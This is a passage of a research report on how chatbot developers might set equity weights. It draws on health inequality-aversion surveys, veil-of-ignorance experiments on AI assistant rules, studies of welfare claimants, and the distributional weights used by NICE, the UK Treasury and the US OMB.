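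| Netherlands | 62 and 74 | 5.36 | 2.6 |

The York respondents gave the worse-off group almost the same weight as the later English respondents did, but with a five-year gap, that weight implies a very high ε. An ε of 28.9 would give a weight of 166 if applied to the English gap of 12 years.

In the surveys in the second, third and fourth rows, the median respondent gave the same seven answers, choosing B five times and then A twice. The values of ε differ only because the researchers described different starting levels, so the American values of 9.1 and 10.95 don't show that Americans care less about health inequality than the English do. Applying those two values to English data would give weights of about 5 and 8.5, even though the answers behind them were identical.

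### Does anybody have a constant ε?

Horn and colleagues tested whether people have a fixed ε by giving each Norwegian respondent two sets of choices, one with a larger baseline gap than the other. With a fixed ε, both sets should have revealed roughly the same value for each person, but the researchers found no convincing agreement. Kolm's formula did not solve the problem, so people's preferences may not fit constant aversion to either relative or absolute inequality.

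One possible explanation is that people focus on the gains on offer and pay little attention to the starting levels. Suppose someone is always willing to take four years from the richest to give half a year to the poorest. This implies an ε of 10.95 if the starting levels are 62 and 74 years, but about 29 if they are 70 and 74. Other possible explanations are that people have considered views about large and small gaps that a single number cannot express, or that many answer somewhat at random.

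All three explanations are a problem for indirect weights, which are supposed to adjust automatically as a gap closes. An ε estimated from one gap is weak evidence of what the same people would want at another. A developer could ask about several gaps and use a separate weight for each, but would then need to survey people again if the model's performance moved outside the range covered. Alternatively, the developer could keep ε constant for consistency and admit that this is the analyst's choice rather than the public's.

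### Question format, labels and videos

Other question formats give much lower weights. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 British studies, of which eight found aversion to inequality in lifetime health, two found none and five had mixed results. In one study, people gave only 1.37 times as much weight to extending the life of someone who would otherwise die at 60 as to extending the life of someone who would otherwise die at 80. A choice experiment with similar ages put the weight at 0.94, slightly favouring the person who would live longer. In another study, 92 per cent of respondents thought that a poor patient with a life expectancy of 70 and a rich one with a life expectancy of 85 should have equal priority for treatment.

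People may also agree with principles that conflict. In a council of 26 members of the public, 60 per cent favoured concentrating resources on the most disadvantaged, but 83 per cent also wanted resources to go where they would have the greatest effect on the whole population. *Eliciting Trade-Offs Between Equity and Efficiency* (Cadham and Prosser, 2023) reviews 77 papers covering 29 countries, which used varied methods and also found mixed preferences.

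McNamara and colleagues conclude that the British public seems more averse to health gaps between social classes than to gaps between anonymous groups. However, all four benefit trade-off studies in their review named social groups, while the person trade-offs and discrete choice experiments all used anonymous ones. The stronger aversion could therefore come from the group labels or from the question format.

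The Dutch survey helps to separate the two, because the same people answered the same questions with and without income labels. Among those whose income weights the researchers could estimate, about 52 per cent treated rich and poor alike once health was taken into account, 31 per cent gave the poor extra weight and 18 per cent gave the rich extra weight. Everyone saw the version without labels first, so some people may have repeated their answers. But *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023) used a different experiment to separate the two kinds of aversion, and about 72 per cent of its British participants were neutral about income. Mentioning income probably affects the answers less than the choice of question format does.

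How much people object to a gap seems to depend on what they believe caused it. In two studies with 1,321 British and American participants, *Why are socioeconomic health inequalities unacceptable* found that people objected most to differences in life expectancy when the question attributed them to income, education, class or neighbourhood, and least when it attributed them to lifestyle choices or genetics.

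The largest shift came from a short animation, which Cookson, Ali and colleagues tested in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* (2018). They invited 60 people to events in York and gave half of them the paper questionnaire. At first, 75.9 per cent of this group gave maximin or egalitarian answers. The group then watched the animation, in which characters argued for different views, answered some questions about it and completed the questionnaire again. The share fell to 20.7 per cent. The median answer had been egalitarian, which fits no value of ε, but now implied an ε of 10.9.

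The other half used an interactive version that showed how each choice affected total health and the gap. Before the film, only 23.3 per cent gave maximin or egalitarian answers, but 26.7 per cent were pro-rich, compared with nobody in the paper group. The slider started at the pro-rich end of the scale, which may have influenced their answers.

It is hard to say whether the film informed people or persuaded them. The researchers point out that it called the egalitarian character a "Socialist" and gave the last and longest speech to a "pragmatic" character who combined the other views. But the egalitarian spoke first and was the only one to speak twice. The English survey that produced the value of 10.95 used this animation, and Shimamoto and colleagues used a shortened version. A health service or AI developer that adopts such a value therefore relies on the film's script as well as on public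 opinion. It should publish the script and test at least one alternative.

### Excluded respondents and divided opinion

Many answers to all these surveys were unusable. Shimamoto and colleagues could not use 54 per cent of theirs, usually because people had switched back and forth, switched in the wrong direction or answered "equally good" too many times. Slejko and colleagues report that 47 per cent of answers to the English survey were unusable, as were 37 per cent of answers to their own, even after they had used the quiz to remove people who misunderstood the task.

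The Dutch researchers kept all respondents until the end, so they could see the effect of excluding some. Only 26 per cent of people who failed the checks on comprehension, speed or consistency gave answers that fitted a category in both versions, compared with 85.5 per cent of those who passed the strictest checks. Extreme answers also became rarer, with the share who always chose A falling from 18.3 to 1.1 per cent and the share who always chose B from 19.8 to 4.9 per cent. This suggests that many apparent extremists in less selective surveys had not engaged with the question.

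But the checks were more likely to exclude older, poorer and less educated respondents, which is a concern in a survey about priority for the poor. The researchers reweighted the remaining responses by age, sex and education, but this cannot correct for differences in opinion between, for example, less educated people who passed the checks and those who failed.

The two American surveys show how much results can depend on screening. In the lightly screened one, 65 per cent of the people in the analysis gave the same answer all seven times, split almost evenly between A and B, compared with 27 per cent in the other. Shimamoto and colleagues accept that their respondents may have been more confused, more polarised or both. Their slower respondents gave more moderate answers. Among the 104 people who spent at least 15 minutes on the questionnaire, not counting the length of the video, the median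 ε was only about 4.5. Thirty per cent of the sample preferred A in the first choice, where B was better for both total health and equality. Some may really want to favour the rich, but careless answering seems at least as likely.

A median does not show this kind of division. The category containing the American median of 9.1 had only 35 people, or 8 per cent of the sample, so a small change in the exclusions can move the result a long way. Removing 37 of the 154 people who always chose B would cut the median ε to about 4.5 and the weight from 7.2 to 2.6. Removing 43 of the 132 who always chose A would make the median ε infinite.

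Even when opinion is divided, the median marks the point at which the majority changes sides. In this survey, 53 per cent preferred B in the fifth choice and 41 per cent in the sixth. The median does not show that Americans broadly agree on a weight of seven. Reporting how many people support each option in a particular decision would be more informative. The Dutch researchers did this for a choice between one extra year for the poorer half of the population and two for the richer half. Depending on the formula, between 65.5 and 70.6 per cent of participants had values that favoured the poorer half.

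### What a question about chatbots would have to specify

A developer cannot use an ε for lifetime health as the ε for help from a chatbot. Values of ε vary by subject even within economics, and Cookson and colleagues note that surveys about income typically find a median between 0.5 and 3. The developer would have to write a new questionnaire and make several decisions that health researchers have already made for their surveys.

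The survey question must describe a benefit that respondents can picture and the developer can measure, such as the number of people who file a correct appeal. If the question refers only to "better answers" or "a higher reward", each respondent will imagine a different scale.

The choice of groups needs more thought for chatbots than for health, where the richest fifth is also the healthiest. The Atkinson formula would favour the rich if they were in poorer health, but the benefit trade-off surveys never include that case, and Slejko and colleagues doubt that the public's concern is symmetrical. The results for Singaporean English suggest that a chatbot could realistically serve a richer group worse. Respondents could first choose for two anonymous groups that differ only in how well the chatbot serves them. A second round could describe the badly served group as poorer, and a third could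 describe it as richer. Comparing the rounds would separate concern about poor service from concern about disadvantage in life. The descriptions should also be neutral about causes, since respondents may give "people who write carelessly" and "people writing in their second language" different weights for the same gap.

The baseline gap should be measured on the actual model, and respondents should see at least two gaps, as in Norway. The changes should be no larger than an update could achieve. Ali, Tsuchiya and Asaria (2017) observed in *How Robust Are Value Judgments of Health Inequality Aversion?* that health surveys have typically used abstract scenarios with unrealistically large reductions in inequality.

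Finally, the question has to show what the better-served group gives up. In the health surveys, both programmes make everyone healthier, so the rich only forgo a gain. Retraining a chatbot with equity weights could make it worse for some current users, and people may find that harder to accept than a smaller improvement. The survey should therefore include both cases.

A first question might read:

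> A chatbot helps people appeal when an office refuses them a benefit. Its users fall into two groups of equal size. Out of every 100 people in each group, 80 in group H and 50 in group L file a correct appeal. The company can afford one of two updates, which cost the same. With update A, 90 in group H and 54 in group L would file a correct appeal. With update B, 84 in group H and 56 in group L would. Which update should the company choose? You can also answer that they are equally good.

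Update A produces 14 more correct appeals for every 100 people in each group, and update B produces 10. Someone who found them equally good would have an ε of about 2.4 and would count a small gain for group L about three times as much as the same gain for group H. Later questions would change only the figure of 56:

| Group L's result with B | ε if A and B seem equally good | Weight on group L |
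|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 58 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 57 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 56 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 54.5 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 54 | infinite | infinite |

The half-point step near the bottom is there because so many medians in the health surveys fell into the last category before infinity. (In the questionnaire itself, "109 out of every 200" would be easier to understand than 54.5.)

Another version could test reactions to an actual loss by having update B lower group H from 80 to 77 while raising group L. Respondents should also say which group they think they belong to, because in the American survey with intensive screening, people who considered themselves better off had a median ε of 5.97, half that of everyone else.

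The hardest part may be reaching group L. A long written questionnaire with charts and a quiz would screen out many weak readers and people who are not fluent in its language, and these are the users whose weight is in question. Interviewers could read the choices aloud in several languages and use rows of figures instead of charts. These interviews would cost more per response than an online panel, but a comprehension check would be less likely to exclude people for the same difficulties that make the chatbot serve them badly.

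## Experiments in which people choose a rule for an AI assistant

In a few experiments, participants choose the rule that an AI system will follow, sometimes with their own earnings at stake. Benefit trade-off surveys, by contrast, ask people to compare two outcomes for others. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies at DeepMind with 2,508 participants. Each participant decided whether an AI assistant in a game should help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the group's total.

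The design comes from Rawls, who proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will hold. He expected them to put the worst off first, while Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up benefits, expected them to maximise the total.

### The harvesting game

Participants joined a group of four in which each player harvested trees in a separate field and earned a larger bonus for a larger harvest. Some fields were dense and others sparse. An AI assistant could add to any player's harvest, and it collected more in the dense fields. The participant chose whether to instruct it to help the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round" or to "collect as many trees as possible". Bar charts showed how each instruction would affect each player. The control group knew which field they had when they chose, and the veil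 group found out afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but participants believed they were people in every study except the fourth.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio for choosing priority (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with moving figures | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
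| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Instructions labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect (P = 0.21) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the veil group chose priority for the disadvantaged more often than the control group did. If 40 per cent of the control group chose it, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63 per cent of the veil group did, and a ratio of 9.3 about 86 per cent. The two large studies give a better estimate of the size of the effect, because the interval for the first study is so wide.

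Afterwards, participants imagined another round in a newly drawn field and said which instruction they would choose for it. The researchers looked at those who had benefited from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it. In study 2, among such people who had first chosen priority for the disadvantaged, 66 per cent of the veil group and 30 per cent of the control group kept that choice. Among those who had first chosen to maximise the total, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent respectively.

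These figures bear on whether a developer could defend equity weights to the users who lose by them. They probably overstate how firmly people would hold to the rule, because the second round was hypothetical and keeping the rule cost nobody any money. The two groups also differed in who had chosen priority. In the control group, the disadvantaged players who chose it knew it would benefit them, so it is unsurprising that many dropped it once it no longer did. Even among those who chose it behind the veil, a third of the people who would now lose by it abandoned it.

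### Fairness or caution?

Someone behind the veil might choose priority out of concern for others or to insure against drawing a sparse field. The motive matters because Buchak's theory bases the weights on caution. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices and measured their attitudes to risk. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in the veil group's choices, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political orientation.

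This comparison is biased towards fairness. People explained their choice after making it, and anyone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair, whereas the risk measure came from a general questionnaire. Study 4 also gives some evidence against the fairness explanation, because the veil still had an effect when participants knew that there was nobody else in the group to be fair to. Self-protection could explain that, or people may have applied a habit of fairness to a game that resembled a social situation. The experiments make it doubtful that the choice measures caution alone, but they do not cleanly separate caution from fairness.

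### What the neutral labels changed

In study 5, participants saw the same bar charts, but with "Principle A" and "Principle B" in place of the two instructions. The difference between the veil group and the control group was no longer significant. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words for the veil to prompt effective moral reasoning. Even with only the charts, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did (odds ratio 2.4).

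The original wording may also have favoured the first instruction, which mentions disadvantaged players, while the second mentions only trees. Both groups read the same words, so the wording alone can't explain the difference between them. But a sympathetic phrase may sway people more when they don't know which rule will benefit them, because they have little else to base their choice on. A fairer test would describe both rules in terms of people, for example "help the players with the fewest trees" and "help the players whose harvest will grow most".

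The analysis in study 5 included only 196 people, so it could also have missed a moderate effect and does not show that the veil has no effect without words. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) write that people who did not know their position consistently preferred priority in all five versions of the game. That may be true of the veil group alone, but only a comparison with the control group can show whether the veil changed anybody's choice, and in the fifth version that comparison was inconclusive. Anyone who asks the public to choose a rule for a chatbot should therefore try several wordings and publish the results for each.

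### Why two options cannot give a value of ε

A choice between two rules shows only whether the priority a person gives to the disadvantaged is above or below a threshold. Suppose four players would harvest 10, 20, 40 and 60 trees without help. An assistant that maximises the total adds 20 trees for each of the two best-placed players. An assistant that gives priority to the disadvantaged adds 10 trees for each of the two worst-placed players, or only 2 each if their fields are very sparse.

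| Rule | Harvests | Average | Preferred to maximising if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 10, 20, 60, 80 | 42.5 | – |
| Priority, 10 extra trees each | 20, 30, 40, 60 | 37.5 | ε is above about 0.6 |
| Priority, 2 extra trees each | 12, 22, 40, 60 | 33.5 | ε is above about 1.6 |

When priority adds 10 trees, someone with an ε of 0.7 and someone who strictly follows maximin give the same answer. If every participant chose priority, the researchers would learn only that everyone's ε was above 0.6. Someone who chose priority when it added 10 trees but not when it added 2 would have an ε between 0.6 and 1.6. Finding a value for ε takes a series of such choices with different numbers of added trees, as in the benefit trade-off surveys. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) instead asks respondents how much an extra unit of life satisfaction is worth at each of seven starting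 levels, and estimates inequality aversion from how fast their answers fall as the starting level rises.

Weidinger and colleagues also did not test options between the two rules. They call their first rule prioritarian but describe it as maximising the minimum, which is maximin. Prioritarians weigh the size of the gains and might well refuse to give up a large total for two extra trees. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes the procedure of the best-known earlier experiment, in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students discuss principles for distributing income until they agreed unanimously on one. These students tended to support a guaranteed minimum with maximisation above it, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such hybrids for AI.

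### Extensions since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated the harvesting experiment directly. *NormCoRe* reruns the older student experiment with AI agents in place of people. The agents' judgements can differ from the students' and can vary with the model and the language of the discussion, so a developer could not safely replace real participants with simulated ones.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, offered people more than two options. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a local health department, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

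| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian picks proposal two, which has the largest sum. Under Nash welfare, which is equivalent to an ε of 1, the best choice is proposal three because it has the largest product. When people saw only the numbers, 54 per cent of answers across scenarios where these rules disagreed matched Nash welfare and 17 per cent matched the sum. With charts, 67 to 76 per cent matched Nash welfare. In a separate comparison, people also preferred Nash welfare to maximin.

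The results suggest a moderate aversion to inequality, between none and maximin. They do not show that people's ε is 1, because any value over about 0.47 selects proposal three in the scenario above. The phrase "best compromise" may also steer people away from lopsided proposals that they would accept if asked which was best overall. Participants learned how much each group would gain but not how well off it already was, so a group counted as worse off if it gained less. The same problem arises when a developer uses a baseline model as the zero point.

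Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice between the sum and Nash welfare matters. The two rules disagreed in 17 per cent of scenarios with randomly drawn outcomes. In existing collections of moral problems, they disagreed in 15 per cent of one set of everyday dilemmas but in only 0.7 per cent of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers regard these figures as rough.

### When the public misjudges the people affected

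People behind a veil of ignorance have to imagine what each position would be like. This is easy in the harvesting game, because everybody wants more trees. It is harder when the positions belong to people whose lives differ from one's own, as Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) showed in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI systems that decide welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them.

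In the first study, 987 Americans saw 36 combinations of speed and error, in which the AI took one to six weeks less than the usual eight and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. They rated each combination from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points.

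The other participants had to answer as they thought a member of the opposite group would. The second study repeated this with 1,462 people in Britain and paid them for accurate predictions. About half of the participants received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes.

| Average error in predicting the other group's willingness to use AI | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants predicting claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
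| Claimants predicting non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

In Britain, only the non-claimants were clearly wrong. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a current claimant did not measurably improve their predictions. In the American study, both groups were wrong, and the difference between their errors was small.

In a third study, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans choose between pairs of AI systems, which removed the question of whether to use AI at all. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave slightly less weight to accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, with an error of 4.9 percentage points on accuracy. Claimants made a larger error on accuracy, underestimating its importance to non-claimants by 8.0 points. The claim that claimants understand non-claimants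 better than non-claimants understand them therefore holds in this study for speed but not for accuracy.

The gaps are modest, but averaging answers across the general public would hide most of them. About a fifth of the American sample were claimants. If their average answer is 5.9 points below everyone else's, including them lowers the overall average by only about 1.2 points, even though the decisions affect claimants far more than non-claimants.

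Reweighting the public's answers doesn't solve this, because an equity weight multiplies a gain that somebody has to estimate first. A non-claimant with a very high ε might sincerely want to help claimants and still choose a faster system that wrongly rejects more of them. The whole public can reasonably have a say in how much priority each group should get, since everybody bears the burden of the weights, but evidence of how much a group gains from a response should come from the group itself.

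For a developer, this means recruiting enough people from each badly served group to estimate its preferences separately. Ding and colleagues' method for buying preference labels partly helps. They prove that, with equal direct weights, any ρ below zero maximises a guaranteed minimum for the average label quality of the worst-represented people. But that protects people whom a model predicts badly, and claimants may not be among them, so a developer who wants to be sure of hearing from claimants has to recruit them deliberately.

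### Learning the weights from past decisions

Developers and public bodies already make decisions that help some groups more than others, and these decisions are evidence of how they weight the groups. Of the three policies discussed earlier, P gave groups A and B success rates of 80 and 40, Q gave them 76 and 50, and R gave them 66 and 64. A developer who chose Q acted as if ε were between about 0.85 and 4.6. Further decisions with other success rates would narrow this range.

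Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, work out how many decisions such a method needs. They assume the decision-maker ranks options by a power mean, which equals the Atkinson EDE when p = 1 − ε and each group's weight is its population share. The weights can also differ from population shares, which allows for direct equity weights. The algorithm tries many values of p, fits the weights to the recorded decisions for each one, and keeps the combination that fits best.

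The data must include every group's utility under both options and record which option was chosen. If the weights are known and only p is missing, the number of decisions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 20 groups to 40 raises it by about a quarter. If the weights are also unknown, the same change multiplies it by about 2.5. If the decision-maker errs at random in a share q of the recorded choices, the number needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 1.6 when q is 10 per cent and 25 when q is 40 per cent.

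Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on decisions they simulated from a known p and known weights. The utilities came from a food charity, where earlier researchers had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued each possible destination for a donation. The algorithm's estimates of the weights improved with more data, but its estimates of p varied more when the true value was −1.62 (an ε of 2.62) than when it was +1.62, which favours the better off. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p has little effect on the fit when p is negative. The three policies show how this can happen, since everyone with an ε above 4.6 chooses R, whether their ε is 5 or 50. Past decisions may therefore be least informative about people who care most about the worst off.

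Direct and indirect weights are also hard to tell apart. A developer who chose Q might have no aversion to inequality but count each member of group B between 1.6 and 2.9 times as much as each member of group A. Separating these explanations would require decisions made when the gap was wider or narrower, and ideally some made when group B was ahead. The method also assumes that the utilities are known on a scale with a common zero, which preference comparisons alone cannot supply.

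### Who benefits and who is favoured

In real decisions, a group may come first because it gains more or because the decision-maker values its gains more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate these two reasons using data from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor households on condition that they attended school or saw a doctor regularly. The programme started at different times in randomly chosen villages, so the researchers could first estimate how much each type of household gained. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the programme ranked households.

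The ranking favoured indigenous households, but the 2025 version of the analysis finds no extra weight on them, and if anything a lower one. An earlier version, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated that the programme ranked these households 47 per cent higher than others. But they also gained much more from the money, and after accounting for this, the paper found that the implied weight on them was 11.7 per cent lower. Poorer, larger and less educated households did have extra weight.

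A chatbot developer could copy this approach by testing updates on random samples of users from every group, including groups the update was not meant for, and comparing the measured gains with a record of which updates it released and which it dropped. For the full method, Björkegren and colleagues also require a characteristic that affects how much people gain without affecting how much the decision-maker values them, because otherwise the data can't separate the two. They also have to make a moral choice about which characteristics may carry a weight at all.

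### Learning from unfair decisions

The main objection to learning equity weights from past decisions is that those decisions may contain the unfairness the weights are meant to correct. If a company has always improved its English performance first because English speakers pay more, an algorithm trained on its decisions will learn a low weight for speakers of other languages. Using that weight to train the next model would continue the neglect and make it look like a measured social preference.

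Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a decision-maker could raise ethical problems if the model is wrong, but argue that restricting the model to power means reduces the risk. The restriction offers little protection here, because power means include values of p above 1, which favour the better off, and the unknown weights can be as unequal as the decisions imply. A developer could require equal weights per person and a p of at most 1, but the algorithm would then fit a rule within those limits to decisions that may not have followed one.

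The inferred values can also differ from the decision-maker's real ones. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an analyst who leaves out race when studying a racially biased official's decisions. The bias may then appear as a preference for an income level that is correlated with race. An official may also have been wrong about who would benefit. A low inferred weight then reflects a factual mistake, and the official might change the policy after seeing the result.

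Avoiding the problem by learning only from fair decisions would require somebody to judge which decisions were fair, which already requires a view about the weights. Past decisions are more useful for an audit. PROGRESA's researchers surveyed Mexican residents about which households should have priority and found their answers broadly similar to the weights implied by the programme. A developer could likewise compare the weights implied by its releases with those that the public, including the badly served groups, says it wants. If the developer's decisions imply that a Quechua speaker's gain counts for a tenth of an English speaker's, it would have to explain why or change what it does.

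## Institutions that have used or rejected distributional weights

A developer who wants to set equity weights openly, instead of leaving them implicit in past releases, could learn from public bodies that have tried. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the NHS should pay for new treatments, gives extra weight to patients with severe diseases but has refused to do the same for patients from deprived areas. The UK Treasury weights money by the recipient's income. The US government's budget office introduced similar weights in 2023, and a new administration withdrew them 15 months later.

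### NICE's weights for severe disease

NICE used to give extra weight to treatments that prolonged the lives of people who were close to death. In 2022 it replaced this end-of-life rule with three weights for severity, whose cut-offs appear in NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024):

| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of future QALYs lost to the disease | Number of QALYs lost |
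|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 85% | Under 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 or more |

The loss is the difference between the QALYs patients can expect under current treatment and those people of the same age and sex can expect without the disease. NICE measures this loss both as a proportion and as a number of QALYs, and uses whichever gives the higher weight. Patients who would have had 20 QALYs but can now expect only 2 have lost 90 per cent of them, which gives a weight of 1.2, and 18 QALYs, which gives 1.7. If a drug for these patients costs £45,000 for each QALY it adds, dividing by 1.7 reduces that to about £26,500. In 2025 NICE usually accepted treatments below £20,000 per QALY and sometimes accepted them up to £30,000 or more.

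NICE based the weights on its past decisions, not on a survey. It chose a scheme that would keep the average weight about the same as under the old rule, because a higher average would have taken more money from other patients. The average was 1.125 in 91 decisions up to July 2024, and applying the scheme to 464 earlier decisions gives 1.116. This is only a rough check on the cost to other patients, since it counts every decision equally, whether the drug is for 50 people or 50,000.

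Because the average was fixed, NICE could give priority to new groups of patients only by reducing it for others. The severity weights applied to 35 per cent of decisions, including some on cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D, up from 18 per cent under the old rule. Of the 22 decisions that would probably have met the old criteria, 14 received a weight of only 1.2, whereas the old rule had allowed up to 1.7. Critics blamed the change when NICE turned down Enhertu, a drug for about 1,000 women with advanced breast cancer. NICE replied that the price was too high even with the severity weight, and that nobody could assume the old rule would have given the drug a higher weight.

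*Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, an Office of Health Economics survey of 990 people, suggests that the public would set the cut-offs much lower. Respondents considered a disease severe once it took about 50 per cent of a patient's future health, and very severe at about 65 per cent. The weight they gave to treatment levelled off at about 1.7, the same as NICE's top weight. The drug industry's trade association, whose members would gain from lower cut-offs, paid for the study. Lower cut-offs would also raise spending on these drugs at other patients' expense unless the weights were reduced. Several years after it began using weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7, NICE plans its own survey to test whether they match public values.

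### Why NICE refused weights for deprived groups

In 2023 a company based its case for a new treatment on a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, and NICE had to decide how to treat such evidence. Under NICE's *Support document* (2025), companies may show how a treatment's benefits and costs fall on different social groups, but they may not weight the results. The ban covers formulas with an inequality aversion parameter, such as Atkinson's.

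NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025) accepts that the British public would give up some total health to reduce inequality. NICE declined to set a weight because the survey estimates vary so widely that it is unclear what the surveys measure. It also worried that a fixed weight would be hard to change if later studies contradicted it. NICE decided not to commission research to settle the matter for the time being.

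Some respondents to the consultation wanted NICE to adopt temporary weights while researchers looked for better ones, as it had done with its quality-of-life scores. NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) says the two cases differ because every evaluation needs quality-of-life scores, while an analysis of inequality is optional and can be done without weights.

NICE's appeal to uncertainty seems inconsistent with its severity weights, since it admits that it doesn't know how much extra weight the public wants to give severity either. A better explanation is that NICE already had a weight for dying patients and needed to replace it, but had never had one for deprivation. But counting everyone's QALYs equally is also a choice of weight, and very few respondents in the English survey agreed with it.

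Committees can still approve a treatment at a higher cost per QALY if it would substantially reduce inequality, or insist on a lower cost if it would increase inequality. A committee that accepts £30,000 per QALY instead of £20,000 in effect gives each QALY a weight of 1.5. One respondent made this point, and NICE answered that the committees' discretion is not equivalent to a fixed weight, because their judgement depends on the causes and size of each inequality and on how certain the evidence is. That is true, but this discretion leaves outsiders no way to check whether two committees treated similar inequalities alike.

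Committees have seldom used this discretion. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) reports that by July 2026 they had considered only two company submissions with distributional evidence under the new rules. One committee accepted that pembrolizumab for cervical cancer could reduce inequality and that this could affect the acceptable price. The other concluded that zanidatamab for biliary tract cancer would make a negligible difference. NICE had expected few cases because it reserves the discretion for exceptional circumstances.

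### Income weights in Britain and the United States

The UK Treasury does publish a formula. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its manual for judging public spending, the weight on money going to a group is

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size. The weights are optional, but analysts who use them must also show the unweighted results. The figure of 1.3 is an estimate of how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises, based on a review of international evidence.

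In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies the option of using the same kind of formula with an exponent of 1.4. It appeared in a footnote to Circular A-4, the office's guidance on the costs and benefits of regulations. Small differences in the exponent matter most for groups far from the median:

| Group's income relative to the national median | Exponent 1.0 | UK, 1.3 | US, 1.4 |
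|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Half | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Double | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Five times | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The table includes the first column because the Treasury uses 1.0 for a closely related quantity when it compares costs and benefits in different years. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but keeps 1.0. Even within one department, then, officials who have empirical estimates must still choose which value to use.

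Specialists strongly opposed the American weights, and all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them. One objection is that weighted projects are a wasteful way to help poor people. At a weight of 4.7, an agency could justify spending over $100,000 to protect a poor family's $25,000 house from flooding, when the family would rather have $50,000 in cash. The usual reply is that nobody is offering the cash, since an agency that writes flood rules can't send out cheques and ignoring the family's poverty won't make another agency send them. Developers deciding how a chatbot answers are in a similar position, although they should still check whether a cheaper remedy, such as a telephone helpline, would do more for badly served users.

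Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) identify problems with data and modelling, and suggest that agencies and the National Science Foundation work together on model analyses. The weights would not have applied to the largest benefits of regulation, because OMB exempted reductions in the risk of death, which agencies value equally for rich and poor.

*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB complied in February. The order concerns the burden of regulation in general and does not mention income weights, so the withdrawal was not a judgment about the exponent used to calculate them.

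The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights put everyone's welfare on an equal footing, because a dollar is worth more to somebody with less money. This utilitarian argument makes income weights easier to defend than a prioritarian one would, because an official can present the figure 1.3 as a measurement without claiming that a poor person's well-being matters more than a rich person's.

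Some of this applies to chatbots. If a correct benefit appeal is worth £1,000 to a household on half the median income, the Treasury's formula values it at about £2,460. A developer could use that figure without surveying inequality aversion. But the formula would cover only help with a monetary value, and would not account for users who are badly served but not poor.

### Where the numbers came from

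| Weight | What it depends on | Basis for the number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, 1 to 1.7 | Severity of disease | Same average weight as in past decisions | In use since 2022 |
| NICE, none | Deprivation | Survey estimates judged too uncertain | Committees use discretion |
| UK Treasury, exponent 1.3 | Income | Estimates of how the value of money falls with income | Optional, next to unweighted results |
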